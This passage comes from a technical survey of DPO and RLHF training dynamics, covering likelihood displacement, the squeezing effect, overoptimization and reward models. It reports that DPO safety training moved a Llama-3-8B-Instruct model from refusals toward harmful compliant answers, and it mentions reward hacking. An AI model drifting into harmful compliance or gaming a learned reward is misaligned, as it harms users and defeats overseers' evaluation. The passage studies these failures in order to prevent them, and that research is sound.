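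"The" and "sat" each appear once in both responses, so their counts cancel in the margin. Training raises the parameter for "cat" and lowers the one for "dog" by the same amount, τ, and the margin is 2τ. But the model has no parameter for "the cat sat" as a whole. Raising the parameter for "cat" makes that token more probable at all three positions, including those where the chosen response has "the" and "sat".

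| τ | Margin | "the cat sat" | "the dog sat" | "cat cat cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |
| 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.0219 | 0.0055 | 0.088 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0086 | 0.00016 | 0.467 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.00004 | 0.000000002 | 0.961 |

At a margin of 10, the DPO loss with β = 1 is 0.000045, and the shared-parameter model answers "cat cat cat" 96% of the time. A table with a separate logit for each of the 64 responses has the same margin and loss but gives "the cat sat" a probability of 71%. The loss function, data and starting policy are the same, so only the parameterization can account for the difference.

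Fisch and colleagues prove two general results about this model. Their Proposition 2 shows that gradient descent steps never raise an upper bound on the probability of the chosen response. This bound comes from replacing the normalizer with its largest term. In the example, the bound is e^(−2τ), which starts at 1. The actual probability starts at 1/64, rises by 40% until the margin reaches 1.39, and then falls. The proposition therefore guarantees that the probability in this example eventually collapses, but not that it declines steadily.

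Their Proposition 3 identifies where the probability goes. Let ŷ repeat the token whose count differs most in favor of the chosen response, here "cat". The proof shows that

log π(y_w) − log π(ŷ) = τ·k,

where k is never positive and τ never decreases during training. (The proposition itself is stated for probabilities.) In the example k = −2, so at τ = 5 "cat cat cat" is e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable as the chosen response.

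The value of k depends on how much the two responses overlap. With a vocabulary of six tokens, if the rejected response were "a dog ran", it would share no tokens with "the cat sat", and k would be zero. The probability of the chosen response would rise throughout training, from 1/216 towards a limit of 1/27. Fisch and colleagues conclude that the chosen response degrades fastest when the two responses are similar.

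The collapse can happen even when raters disagree. If three of four prefer "the cat sat", the loss has a finite minimum at a margin of log(3)/β, and training stops there. With β = 1, the margin is 1.10, which is before the peak, and the chosen response ends at a probability of 0.0216, above its starting value. With β = 0.1, a common setting for language models, the margin is 11, and the chosen response ends at a probability of about one in 60,000.

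### Likelihood displacement

A language model's score for a token depends on the text before it, so "cat cat cat" is not a realistic outcome. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a worse one is possible, because training can lower the probability of preferred responses and move probability to responses with the opposite meaning. The paper calls the fall in the probability of preferred responses likelihood displacement.

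A policy with one feature is enough to reproduce this. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, there are three possible answers, and the feature measures willingness to help.

| Answer | Feature | Reference | Margin 1 | Margin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I refuse" (rejected) | −2 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| "I'd rather not" (chosen) | −1 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| "Sure" (unseen) | +1 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

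Raters prefer the polite refusal to the blunt one. The two differ only in that the polite one is slightly more willing, so the only way to increase the margin is to raise the weight on willingness, which favors the compliant answer, "Sure", most. At a margin of 2 the model complies 95% of the time, although both answers in the training pair were refusals. The condition from the one-step formula holds from the start, because the slopes for the chosen and rejected answers are −0.1 and −1.1, and their product, 0.11, exceeds the square of the first, 0.01.

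Razin and colleagues observed the same outcome in a real model. They trained Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe prompts, but its refusal rate on these prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% as probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful responses.

Their analysis leads to a score for each training pair, called centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Hidden embeddings are the vectors that the network computes for each position of a text just before it scores the next token. The CHES score is the inner product of the two responses' summed embeddings, minus the squared length of the chosen response's sum. This has the same form as the condition above, with embeddings in place of slopes. Pairs with high scores are likely to cause displacement. Razin and colleagues compared CHES with edit distance and ordinary embedding similarity on Llama-3-8B, which they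 trained on subsets of UltraFeedback.

Removing the pairs with high length-adjusted scores from the safety data stopped the refusal rate from collapsing. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the form of the loss did not change. A dataset with pairs of dissimilar responses leaves as many policies with equal loss as one with pairs of similar responses, but training reaches a better policy. However, filtering also removes pairs of similar responses, which teach fine distinctions.

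### The squeezing effect

Lowering a response's probability can also concentrate probability on outputs that were already likely. This follows from the softmax, and Ren and Sutherland call it the squeezing effect.

When gradient descent lowers the log-probability of a rejected token l at one position in a text, it lowers the logit of l and raises every other logit in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most probable of the other tokens gets the largest increase. This is because the derivative of log π(l) is 1 − π(l) with respect to the logit of l and −π(k) with respect to the logit of any other token k. The table shows the effect of one step of size 1 on four tokens.

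| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| most probable | 0.700 | 0.799 |
| second | 0.200 | 0.139 |
| third | 0.099 | 0.062 |
| rejected | 0.0010 | 0.0002 |

The rejected token's probability was already close to zero, so it fell by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But the leading token's probability rose by ten points, nearly all of which came from tokens that do not appear in the data.

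Lowering the rejected response also boosts the logits of other responses. In a table with one logit per response, raising the chosen response lowers those logits by the same amount, so the two effects cancel exactly. In a language model, they cancel only while both responses continue the same text. After the responses diverge, the rejected response's tokens follow words that the chosen one doesn't contain, so nothing offsets the boost to alternative tokens at those positions. Because the model's parameters are shared, the boost also affects other texts.

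The size of a step depends on the factor 1 − σ(β·m), which shrinks as the margin m grows. At a margin of 10, the factor is 0.000045 with β = 1, so a pair the model already orders correctly by that margin has almost no further effect. With β = 0.1, it is still 0.27. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that answer questions about images, finds that this damping is often too weak. It attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already considers improbable. The loss on these pairs is small, but the gradient from the rejected response remains disproportionately large and noisy. The paper therefore attributes the problem to the unregulated gradient rather than to preference training itself.

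*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyzes squeezing in a simplified network whose hidden features are free parameters. It extends the model to reinforcement learning, where it defines an influence score for each token that can identify harmful tokens before the update.

### Dispersion to unseen responses

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao et al., 2024) combines several of these observations into an account of a whole training run. First, the rejected response's probability drops drastically. Then the loss stops influencing the chosen response and does little besides suppress the rejected one. Finally, both responses lose probability, which spreads to unseen responses.

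The slope of the DPO loss with respect to the rejected response's probability, π(y_l), is π(y_w)/π(y_l) times as steep as its slope with respect to the chosen response's probability, π(y_w). For β < 1, as π(y_l) approaches zero, the slope for the rejected response grows without limit and the slope for the chosen response approaches zero.

This imbalance can't by itself make the chosen response less probable. Training adjusts logits rather than probabilities, and in a tabular model the two logits move by equal amounts however unequal the probabilities are. Yan and colleagues also find that, for single tokens, the gradients from the two responses are of the same scale. They attribute the chosen response's falling probability to the fact that the two responses "often share many similar tokens and patterns", which again matters because of shared parameters. They expect the lost probability to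 scatter at random over the unseen responses, but the bag-of-words result and the refusals suggest that it moves towards responses that exaggerate the difference between the chosen and the rejected response.

In their toy experiment, a small three-layer neural network assigns probabilities to ten responses for each of four prompts. Four of the responses are chosen, four are rejected, and two never appear in the data. The chosen and rejected responses each start with probability 0.12, and the unseen ones with 0.02. Early in training, the chosen responses gain probability and the rejected ones lose it. Later, the chosen responses also lose probability and the unseen ones gain it. In a tabular policy, a response that only ever wins would never lose probability, so the reversal most likely comes from the network's shared weights.

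Yan and colleagues then trained the 13- and 33-billion-parameter versions of Baichuan2, a Chinese-English language model, on pairs of solutions to mathematics problems. The chosen solutions came from either Baichuan2-33B or the dataset's official answers. The rejected ones came from either Baichuan2-33B or a weaker model, Qwen. The table gives the change in average log-probability per token.

| Chosen from | Rejected from | 13B: chosen | 13B: rejected | 33B: chosen | 33B: rejected |
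|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 | Baichuan2 | −0.050 | −0.059 | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| official answers | Baichuan2 | +0.051 | −0.306 | +0.158 | −0.073 |
| Baichuan2 | Qwen | +0.068 | −0.174 | +0.002 | −0.313 |
| official answers | Qwen | +0.085 | −0.116 | +0.057 | −0.078 |

The chosen responses lost probability only in the first row, where both responses came from Baichuan2. In that row, most of the change for the 13B model was a shift common to both responses, which the loss ignores. Over 200 tokens, a drop of 0.050 in log-probability per token makes the chosen response about 22,000 times less probable, while the margin grows by only 1.8.

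Yet this was the setting in which both models improved most. GPT-4 gave full marks to 37.1% of the 13B model's answers, up from 32.2% before training, and to 47.5% of the 33B model's, up from 44.5%. In the other three rows the 13B model scored between 26.8% and 32.9%. So a falling probability for the chosen responses is not by itself a sign of damage. Some other responses must have gained probability, and for a mathematics problem many of them may be correct solutions in different words. Yan and colleagues did not measure unseen responses in the language models, so the test neither confirms nor rules out dispersion to bad ones.

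They attribute the success of the first row to the slow decline of the rejected responses. That explanation fits the best result but not the ranking of the others. For the 13B model, the rejected responses fell fastest in the second row, which still had the second-highest score of the four.

### Stopping and starting points

All of these effects grow with training, so stopping early limits them. In the bag-of-words example, the best time to stop is at a margin of 1.39, when the probability of "the cat sat" peaks. But the best time differs between pairs. Fisch and colleagues point out that a single stopping time for a whole dataset must balance the collapse of similar pairs against underfitting distinct ones, whose chosen responses are still improving.

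Developers commonly stop DPO training early without intending to. Yan and colleagues note that training on language models usually lasts one epoch, a single pass through the data, whereas they trained their toy network on the same pairs hundreds of times. They designed the toy network to amplify effects that are harder to see in practice. They also argue that the repetition is more realistic than it looks, because common tokens recur in many pairs within an epoch.

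The loss doesn't constrain the free directions, so their final values depend on the initial parameters and the updates. In the linear policy with a second feature that only D has, gradient descent from θ = 0 never changes the second weight, and D ends with the same probability as in the single-feature policy. The policy stays close to the reference in those directions because training starts there. If training on the A–B labels started instead from (0.006, 0.001, 0.745, 0.248), with the reference policy unchanged, the gradient would be zero at the first step, and the model would keep answering A or B 0.7% of the time.

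This also limits what a second round of training can repair. If a model has shifted probability to unseen responses, the pairs it already fits give it no signal to shift that probability back, even though π_ref is still in the loss.

The initial probabilities of the paired responses also matter. Yan and colleagues varied them in the toy network, using 0.12 for responses the model might have written and 0.02 for responses from elsewhere. When the preferred and rejected responses both started at 0.12, the best response peaked at a probability of about 0.6 and little probability went to unseen responses. The researchers explain that a rejected response with a higher starting probability takes longer to vanish, which delays the later stages.

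Recent work extends the step-by-step analysis from one prompt to many. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a formula from Ren and Sutherland to ask how training on one prompt changes the answers to another. Its purpose is to reduce over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests. To first order, the change in the log-probabilities for a prompt x′ after a step on a prompt x is

−η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x).

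G is the slope of the loss with respect to the logits for x. The matrix K, called the neural tangent kernel, describes how changing those logits affects the logits for x′, and A turns logits into log-probabilities. K is zero between different prompts in a tabular policy, but not in a language model. Comparisons for one prompt therefore also shift a language model's policy for prompts that have no comparisons. The formula applies directly only to a single token, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* analyzes only the first token of the answer and approximates K, because the full calculation would not fit in a GPU's memory.

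## Measurements on trained language models

Showing in trained models that the loss leaves the policy undetermined would require two models that have the same margin on every training pair but write noticeably different answers. None of the experiments below makes that comparison. Researchers have instead found less direct evidence: models with similar loss but answers of different quality, probability that moves away from the compared responses, and runs that end differently when only the random seed changes. Each can have other causes.

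### Win rates that rise and then fall

In their 2024 paper on overoptimization, Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and tracked both loss and summary quality. They used Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on example summaries, then trained it for one epoch on 92,000 preference pairs from the TL;DR dataset. They ran every combination of the three sizes, three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven values of β, for a total of 63 runs. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with human-written ones, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that a model won.

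As the policies moved further from the reference, measured by KL divergence, the win rate first rose and then fell. With a small β, most of the 6.9B runs peaked after about a quarter of the epoch, then got worse while the KL divergence kept growing. The 1B model drifted much further from the reference and began to deteriorate almost immediately. IPO stayed closer to the reference than DPO and SLiC did, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline.

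Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already found such a hump in RLHF and fitted it with the curve d·(a − b·log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants. The same form also fits the win rates of DPO, IPO and SLiC, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in d fits about as well. RLHF with a fixed reward model has only one optimal policy, so a hump alone can't show that a loss leaves the policy undetermined.

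The relation between loss and quality is more direct evidence. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the share of pairs with a positive margin correlated much with the win rate. For IPO, that share correlated weakly and positively with the win rate, but only because larger models did better on both, and the correlation disappeared among models of the same size. Models with about the same loss could therefore differ considerably in quality, as one would expect if the loss leaves much of the policy undetermined.

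However, models with the same loss in this experiment could have different margins. A margin of 20 with β = 0.1 gives a DPO loss of 0.127, and so does a margin of 4 with β = 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues also averaged the loss over held-out pairs, and two models can have equal averages but different margins on individual pairs. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three points, so small differences between single checkpoints are weak evidence of a real difference.

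The hump also appears in newer models. Rafailov and colleagues found it for DPO and SLiC with Gemma2-2b on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons (Anthropic-HH). *RePO* (2025) reports it for Llama-3 8B and Gemma-2 9B trained with a loss that has no reference model. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) compares DPO with a variant, SquaredPO, by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR for four epochs. SquaredPO's lead grew with each epoch and was statistically significant from the second epoch on, which the paper attributes to over-optimization by DPO. This gap is weaker evidence than a fall in DPO's own quality would be, and developers usually stop after one epoch.

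### A falling loss and worsening answers

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, which is how often a model gives the chosen response at least as much probability as the rejected one. A positive margin doesn't guarantee a correct ranking, because the margin only measures improvement over the reference policy. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested scored below 60% on common datasets. On one of these datasets, Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked only 42% of pairs correctly, or 54% after an adjustment for length. Chen and colleagues calculated that a model that perfectly optimized the DPO objective on the raters' true preferences would typically have reached 98% or 99%.

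They then trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic-HH, with three seeds each. At the point of lowest validation loss, Pythia had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. The reason is that a correct ranking requires the loss on a pair to fall below

−log σ(β·c), where c = log(π_ref(y_l) / π_ref(y_w)).

The loss starts at 0.693. With β = 0.1, a pair with c = 20 needs a loss below 0.127, and a pair with c = 50 needs one below 0.0067. Training normally stops while the loss is still well above these values, so trained models are far from any minimizer. The argument still applies to them because equal-loss families exist at every loss level. But when two trained models differ in quality, part of the difference may come from their runs having stopped at different points.

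Chen and colleagues also followed one Pythia 2.8B model through an epoch of DPO and had GPT-4 judge 500 of its responses at each stage. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. The test loss was still declining, unlike in ordinary overfitting, where the loss on held-out pairs rises. Chen and colleagues suspect that large margins, reached far from the reference, damage abilities the model acquired in pretraining. The change from a positive to a negative link may also explain why Rafailov and colleagues found almost no correlation over all their checkpoints, although they measured accuracy by the sign of the margin.

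### Other causes of the fall

Length bias is the best-documented alternative explanation. Raters often choose the longer response, and DPO-trained models write increasingly long answers that stop improving after a certain point. Rafailov and colleagues found that the length of a model's own samples predicted their log-ratios better in small models and in models that stayed close to the reference. They also trained the 2.8B model with a correction for length, and its win rate still rose and then fell, so length can't be the only cause of the decline.

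Length bias can also combine with missing comparisons. Labels that favor the longer of two answers contain no evidence about answers twice as long as any in the data. How far a model extends the preference for length then depends on its shared parameters, as it did for the policy with a single feature for willingness to help.

Wrong labels could also reduce quality. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels in Anthropic-HH and trained Pythia 2.8B on the data with DPO. The model's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 57.0% at the highest rate of random flips, and to 52.0% when the flips depended on length. Flipping labels changes the margins that minimize the loss but not the number of free dimensions, so it would harm a model even if the data determined the policy completely. The falling test loss in Chen and colleagues' experiment does not rule out wrong labels as a cause, because if the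 training and test labels share a bias, the test loss improves as the model learns that bias.

The preference model may also be wrong. When people disagree in ways that a single reward per response can't represent, fitting the labels better may not produce better answers. The judge can also differ from the raters. People labeled the TL;DR and Anthropic-HH pairs, but GPT-4 scored the trained models, so a model's win rate could fall even if it learned exactly what the raters wanted.

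In the ideal case, drawing comparisons from the current policy removes the ambiguity, so training on fresh samples partly tests whether missing comparisons cause performance to decline. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes earlier work in which online methods also deteriorated, but performed better at a given KL divergence than methods that train on a fixed dataset. The deterioration suggests that missing comparisons are not the only cause. The better performance is consistent with their being one of several causes, although fresh data can also differ in quality.

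### Changing the model that training starts from

If the loss leaves the policy undetermined, the result should depend on the starting model. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) varied the starting model in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, using SafeRLHF, a dataset of over 30,000 pairs of responses labeled for helpfulness and safety. They treated the more helpful response as preferred when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They began with Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, and suspected that DPO would perform poorly because this model's outputs differ from the responses in SafeRLHF.

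To reduce the mismatch, they fine-tuned the model on safe responses from SafeRLHF before training it with DPO. The table gives the share of safe answers and a helpfulness score relative to Beaver, the model released with the dataset. Separate evaluation models produced both scores.

| Training | Helpfulness | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca fine-tuning only | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO from the Alpaca model | −4.19 | 55.4% |
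| DPO after extra fine-tuning on safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| the same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| the same, also without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| iterative DPO, round 1 | −3.22 | 86.7% |
| iterative DPO, round 4 | −2.96 | 99.9% |

The extra fine-tuning raised the share of safe answers by 16.4 points with the same preference data and loss. This is consistent with the view that the preference pairs alone don't determine the result. But the fine-tuned model replaced both the starting point and the reference policy, and a new reference policy changes the minimizer even when it is unique. Fine-tuning on safe responses also teaches safe answers directly, so part of the gain may not come from DPO. A cleaner experiment would keep the reference policy fixed and change only the initial parameters.

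Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe made the model safer and more helpful, because training on those pairs rewards it for preferring one unsafe answer to another. Removing pairs in which both responses were safe also made the model safer, but much less helpful, because those pairs contained the labels about helpfulness.

For iterative DPO, Xu and colleagues generated new responses with the model they had fine-tuned on safe responses, labeled them with a learned reward model, and replaced the reference policy after each round. Nearly all answers were safe by the second round, but helpfulness stayed close to −3 even though the fresh data reduced the mismatch between the preference data and the model's outputs. The experiment also changed the source of the labels and the amount of training, so it does not isolate the effect of the mismatch.

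### Where the probability goes

In toy simulations, where one can list every response, several of these groups saw DPO move probability to unseen responses. It is harder to measure this in a language model. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, about 640 pairs, and tracked

log(π(y_w) + π(y_l)).

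Under DPO this quantity fell steadily. Cho and colleagues conclude that unseen responses gained what the pair lost.

The conclusion is correct, but the probability involved is tiny. If a response has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰. Unseen responses therefore held almost all the probability before training, and they still do if the pair becomes a billion times less likely. The effect on users depends on how training redistributes probability among the unseen responses. Cho and colleagues expect responses similar to those in the pair to lose probability too, which would make the shift large, but the quantity they tracked does not include those responses.

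The KL divergence is more informative because it averages the log-ratio over the model's own outputs, nearly all of which are unseen. Cho and colleagues measured a KL divergence of 372 for the DPO model after 100 epochs, so a typical answer was e^372 times as probable under the trained model as under the reference. The reference would almost never produce such text. The KL divergence doesn't measure the quality of that text. In the runs by Rafailov and colleagues, it rose almost continuously, both while the summaries improved and while they got worse.

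Cho and colleagues chose these settings to make the training dynamics visible. When they trained on the full dataset for at most three epochs, with a learning rate 50 to 100 times lower, DPO improved the model's score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, from 23.0 to 25.3. They ran each configuration once, so part of this gain may be due to chance.

Two other papers measured specific responses outside the preference pair and found opposite results. *Gradient-Gated DPO* trained Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH. The margin grew by 14.45, while the log-probability of chosen responses fell by 11.90 and that of unrelated response variants fell by 27.55. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) tracked a third response that was not preferred but had a high probability before DPO. Its probability rose during training, as did that of the chosen responses.

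The squeezing effect would explain both results, because it shifts probability from unlikely outputs to ones that are already likely. The unrelated variants may have been improbable from the start. Other responses must have gained the probability that those in the Pythia experiment lost, but measuring a few selected texts can't show which ones.

The probability of chosen responses also normally falls at first. Rafailov and colleagues explain that developers usually train the reference policy on the chosen responses, so the average log-ratio of those responses is approximately −KL(π_ref ‖ π). This average starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the policy moves away from the reference. In their experiments, the win rate rose as the average fell, and declined only after the average had fallen past a certain point.

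### Runs that differ only in the seed

A random seed typically determines the order of the training pairs and, in some methods, the initial values of added parameters. Different seeds could lead to different policies unless the loss has a single minimum and training reaches it. A small difference between seeds is not evidence that the policy is unique, because all runs start from the same model and may drift in the same direction. Nor does a large difference prove that the loss has several minima, since runs that stop early can end at different policies even when there is only one.

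The measured variation between training seeds differs across studies. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used DPO to train Qwen3-4B to describe its own internal activations. Over five seeds, DPO raised the main score by 0.089 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.010. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) tested 20 DPO variants on grade-school math problems, also with five seeds. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DPO solved 49.8% of the problems on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and IPO solved 52.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points. One might expect a smaller spread from IPO because its target margin is finite, but with five seeds each, the difference in spread falls just short of significance at the 5% level.

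In the same experiments, 12 of the 20 variants each ended with exactly the same loss for every seed. For those variants, the seed probably did not affect training, and any spread in their scores would come from randomness in generating the test answers. If standard DPO is one of them, its 2.3-point spread would not be evidence about the loss.

Two training runs can also have the same average score but differ on some types of question. *CaveBench* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B twice with SimPO, a pairwise loss without a reference model, from the same starting point and on the same data. Both runs scored 57.2% overall, but on sequences of four events they scored 57.0% and 55.0%. Two runs with KTO, which learns from single responses labeled good or bad, differed more, scoring 35.0% and 41.5% on the same 200 four-event questions. KTO's loss is not DPO-style, so its larger spread is not evidence of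 how much runs vary under pairwise losses.

Correctness scores also reveal little about questions with no correct answer, where different policies can be equally acceptable. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three models with five different sequences of post-training methods and measured how often their answers agreed with Democratic positions. Every run was repeated with three seeds on the same training examples. Depending on the model and the sequence, the typical standard deviation of the agreement score across seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076. Some sequences include reinforcement learning, which adds random sampling of its own, so this spread can't be attributed to a loss on pairs.

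## Comparison with a separately trained reward model

Training a separate reward model on the same preference pairs does not remove the ambiguity, because the learned reward has the same free constants as a DPO policy. RLHF has only one optimal policy for a fixed reward, but the pairs do not determine the reward. In their 2024 paper on overoptimization, Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline of DPO-trained models to an underconstrained loss and suggest that RLHF may decline for different reasons, but learning a reward from the same pairs is underconstrained too.

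A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output layer that turns a response into a single number, r(y). Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) over the observed pairs. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response in a component leaves these differences unchanged, so the null-space argument applies to r as it does to the log-ratio f.

In the four-response example, with three labels for A over B and one for B over A, the best-fitting reward for A is higher than that for B by log 3, or about 1.10, while the rewards for C and D can take any value. The table gives four reward functions with the same loss, 0.562 per label, and the optimal RLHF policy for each when β = 1.

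| r(A) | r(B) | r(C) | r(D) | π(A) | π(B) | π(C) | π(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.573 | 0.096 | 0.248 | 0.083 |
| 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.462 | 0.077 | 0.346 | 0.115 |
| 1.10 | 0 | 6.21 | 6.21 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.745 | 0.248 |
| 1.10 | 0 | −5 | −5 | 0.856 | 0.143 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

All four policies also minimize the DPO loss. The third policy answers A or B only 0.7% of the time, and RLHF would reach it by correctly optimizing a reward that fits the labels as well as any other reward.

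### When the two solution sets are equal

The match holds in general if the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. In the RLHF optimum for a reward function r, β times the margin of a pair equals the difference between the two responses' rewards, so the policy's DPO loss equals the reward-learning loss of r. Conversely, any policy that gives every response a positive probability is the RLHF optimum for the reward β·f(y). The DPO minimizers are therefore exactly the RLHF optima of the best-fitting rewards. The same holds for IPO and SLiC if the reward model uses the same function g.

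The proof assumes that rewards and policies are unrestricted. In practice, the reward network and the policy network may each be able to express functions that the other can't, in which case neither set of solutions has to contain the other.

Gradient descent doesn't make the methods differ either, as long as both are tabular. If all four rewards start at zero, training raises r(A) and lowers r(B) by equal amounts until they are 1.10 apart. The resulting rewards match the first row of the table up to a constant, and their RLHF optimum is the policy that tabular DPO reaches with the same labels.

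### A third response with probability zero

Xu and colleagues reach a different conclusion in their Theorem 4.1. They prove that the policies found by Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm developers most often use for RLHF, are a proper subset of those that minimize the DPO loss. They are a subset because, by the identity above, each best-fitting reward leads to a policy that minimizes the DPO loss. Xu and colleagues use a counterexample with three responses to show that the subset is proper.

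| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| a DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| the PPO solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The only label ranks y₁ above y₂. If a and b are the probabilities of y₁ and y₂, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). This loss is zero whenever b = 0 and a > 0, so y₃ can have any probability below one. PPO can't produce the policy in the second row, because the RLHF optimum multiplies the reference probability of y₃ by a finite factor, and that reference probability is zero, so y₃ keeps probability zero.

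No finite rewards minimize the loss when all raters agree, as they do with a single label. Three labels preferring y₁ and one preferring y₂ would avoid this. With β = 1, the policy (0.075, 0.025, 0.9) then minimizes the DPO loss, but RLHF still cannot produce it.

However, the theorem depends on y₃ having a reference probability of exactly zero, which a softmax never produces. Suppose that the reference probability of y₃ is 10⁻⁵⁰. RLHF then gives y₃ nine times the probability of y₁ if the reward of y₃ is higher by β·log(4.5 × 10⁵⁰), which is 117 for β = 1 and 11.7 for β = 0.1. Such a gap is implausibly large, but no preference label rules it out. For language models, the theorem therefore describes a limiting case, and the two sets of policies are equal when rewards are unrestricted. This is why the theorem does not contradict the result of Tang and colleagues that every DPO minimizer is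 an RLHF optimum for some best-fitting reward.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, object to the counterexample on other grounds. They reject the claim that DPO can give probability to an unseen response when the reference gives it none. Their proof is that each training step changes a response's probability in proportion to that probability, so a probability of zero stays zero.

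This is correct for training that starts from the reference policy, but it doesn't refute the theorem, which is about the policies that minimize the loss. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) has the lowest possible loss even if gradient descent from (0.5, 0.5, 0) never gets there.

The objection also has little bearing on a response whose reference probability is tiny but positive. In the update formula used by Ma and colleagues, the probabilities of all unseen responses change by the same proportion, so an improbable response stays improbable. They derive the formula by assuming that the gradients of different responses' scores are nearly orthogonal, which makes the network behave like a table. They justify this by noting that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. But the gradients for two refusals of the same request are not random vectors, and their overlap moved probability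 to harmful answers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Ma and colleagues also trained a policy on 20 prompts with 20 possible responses each and hid some of the prompt–response combinations from the data. DPO's average reward was 4.28 with nothing hidden, 3.98 with 20% hidden and 4.71 with 40% hidden. They infer that unseen responses may cause problems only in extreme synthetic cases. The average reward did not fall steadily in this setting as more combinations were hidden, but it doesn't show how much probability the hidden responses gained.

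### What a separate reward changes

RLHF fixes one reward function before it optimizes the policy, and β then acts on every response. Suppose the reward model matches the third row of the first table, where C and D each have a reward of 6.21. A developer who notices that the policy almost never answers A or B can raise β from 1 to 10 without retraining the reward model. The optimal policy becomes (0.321, 0.144, 0.401, 0.134), which answers A or B 46% of the time, compared with 60% for the reference policy.

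Raising β to 10 in the DPO loss lowers the best odds of A against B from 6 to 2.23, but C and D can still have any share of the probability. In RLHF, an error of e in a component's reward multiplies its odds against other components by exp(e/β), so a larger β reduces the effect of the same error. In DPO, the free constant directly shifts log-probabilities, and no other term in the loss reduces that shift.

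Developers can also clip the rewards from a separate model. If they restrict rewards to a range of width 2 and use β = 1, no response can become more than 7.4 times as probable as it was under the reference policy. A loss on pairs can't enforce such a limit on unseen responses.

RLHF also samples responses from the current policy during training. If an update for A and B makes C more probable through shared parameters, PPO will eventually sample C and subtract β·f(C) from its reward. Later updates then reverse the increase unless C's reward justifies it, whereas nothing in the DPO loss would do so.

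Xu and colleagues tested this in a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, where the best response to each prompt was known. They fitted small neural networks to a limited set of pairs. Both DPO and the learned reward model overrated some unseen responses, and DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO gave these responses a low probability and learned the optimal policy, which Xu and colleagues credit to the KL penalty. Ma and colleagues likewise suspect that PPO handles unseen responses better because of its pull towards the reference policy, not its loss on preferences.

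This protection works only while the errors in the reward are small relative to β. Sampling doesn't add preference labels, and raters often haven't judged the new responses that the policy produces. In their 2024 overoptimization paper, Rafailov and colleagues list this lack of judgments as one of two common explanations for reward hacking, in which the learned reward rises while answer quality falls. They add that the KL penalty alone has not been enough to prevent reward hacking.

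The bag-of-words example shows how RLHF can fail in the same way as DPO. Suppose a reward model scores a response by summing one number per token, and it learns 5 for "cat", −5 for "dog" and 0 for the other tokens. It ranks "the cat sat" above "the dog sat" by a margin of 10, and it gives "cat cat cat" a reward of 15. With β = 1 and the same uniform reference policy, the RLHF optimum answers "cat cat cat" 96% of the time, as the DPO model did at that margin. The KL penalty applies to every response here, and the policy is still optimal for the reward.

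Developers can make a separate reward model more cautious by training several on the same pairs and using, for instance, the lowest score. If one model gives C a reward of 6.21 and another gives it −5, using the lower value keeps the policy away from C. This helps only where the models' scores for unseen responses differ, and models that start from the same pretrained network may make the same errors. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that such ensembles mitigate reward hacking but don't eliminate it. DPO has no separate reward models to combine, although Fisch and colleagues train the policy to match the scores of explicit reward models.

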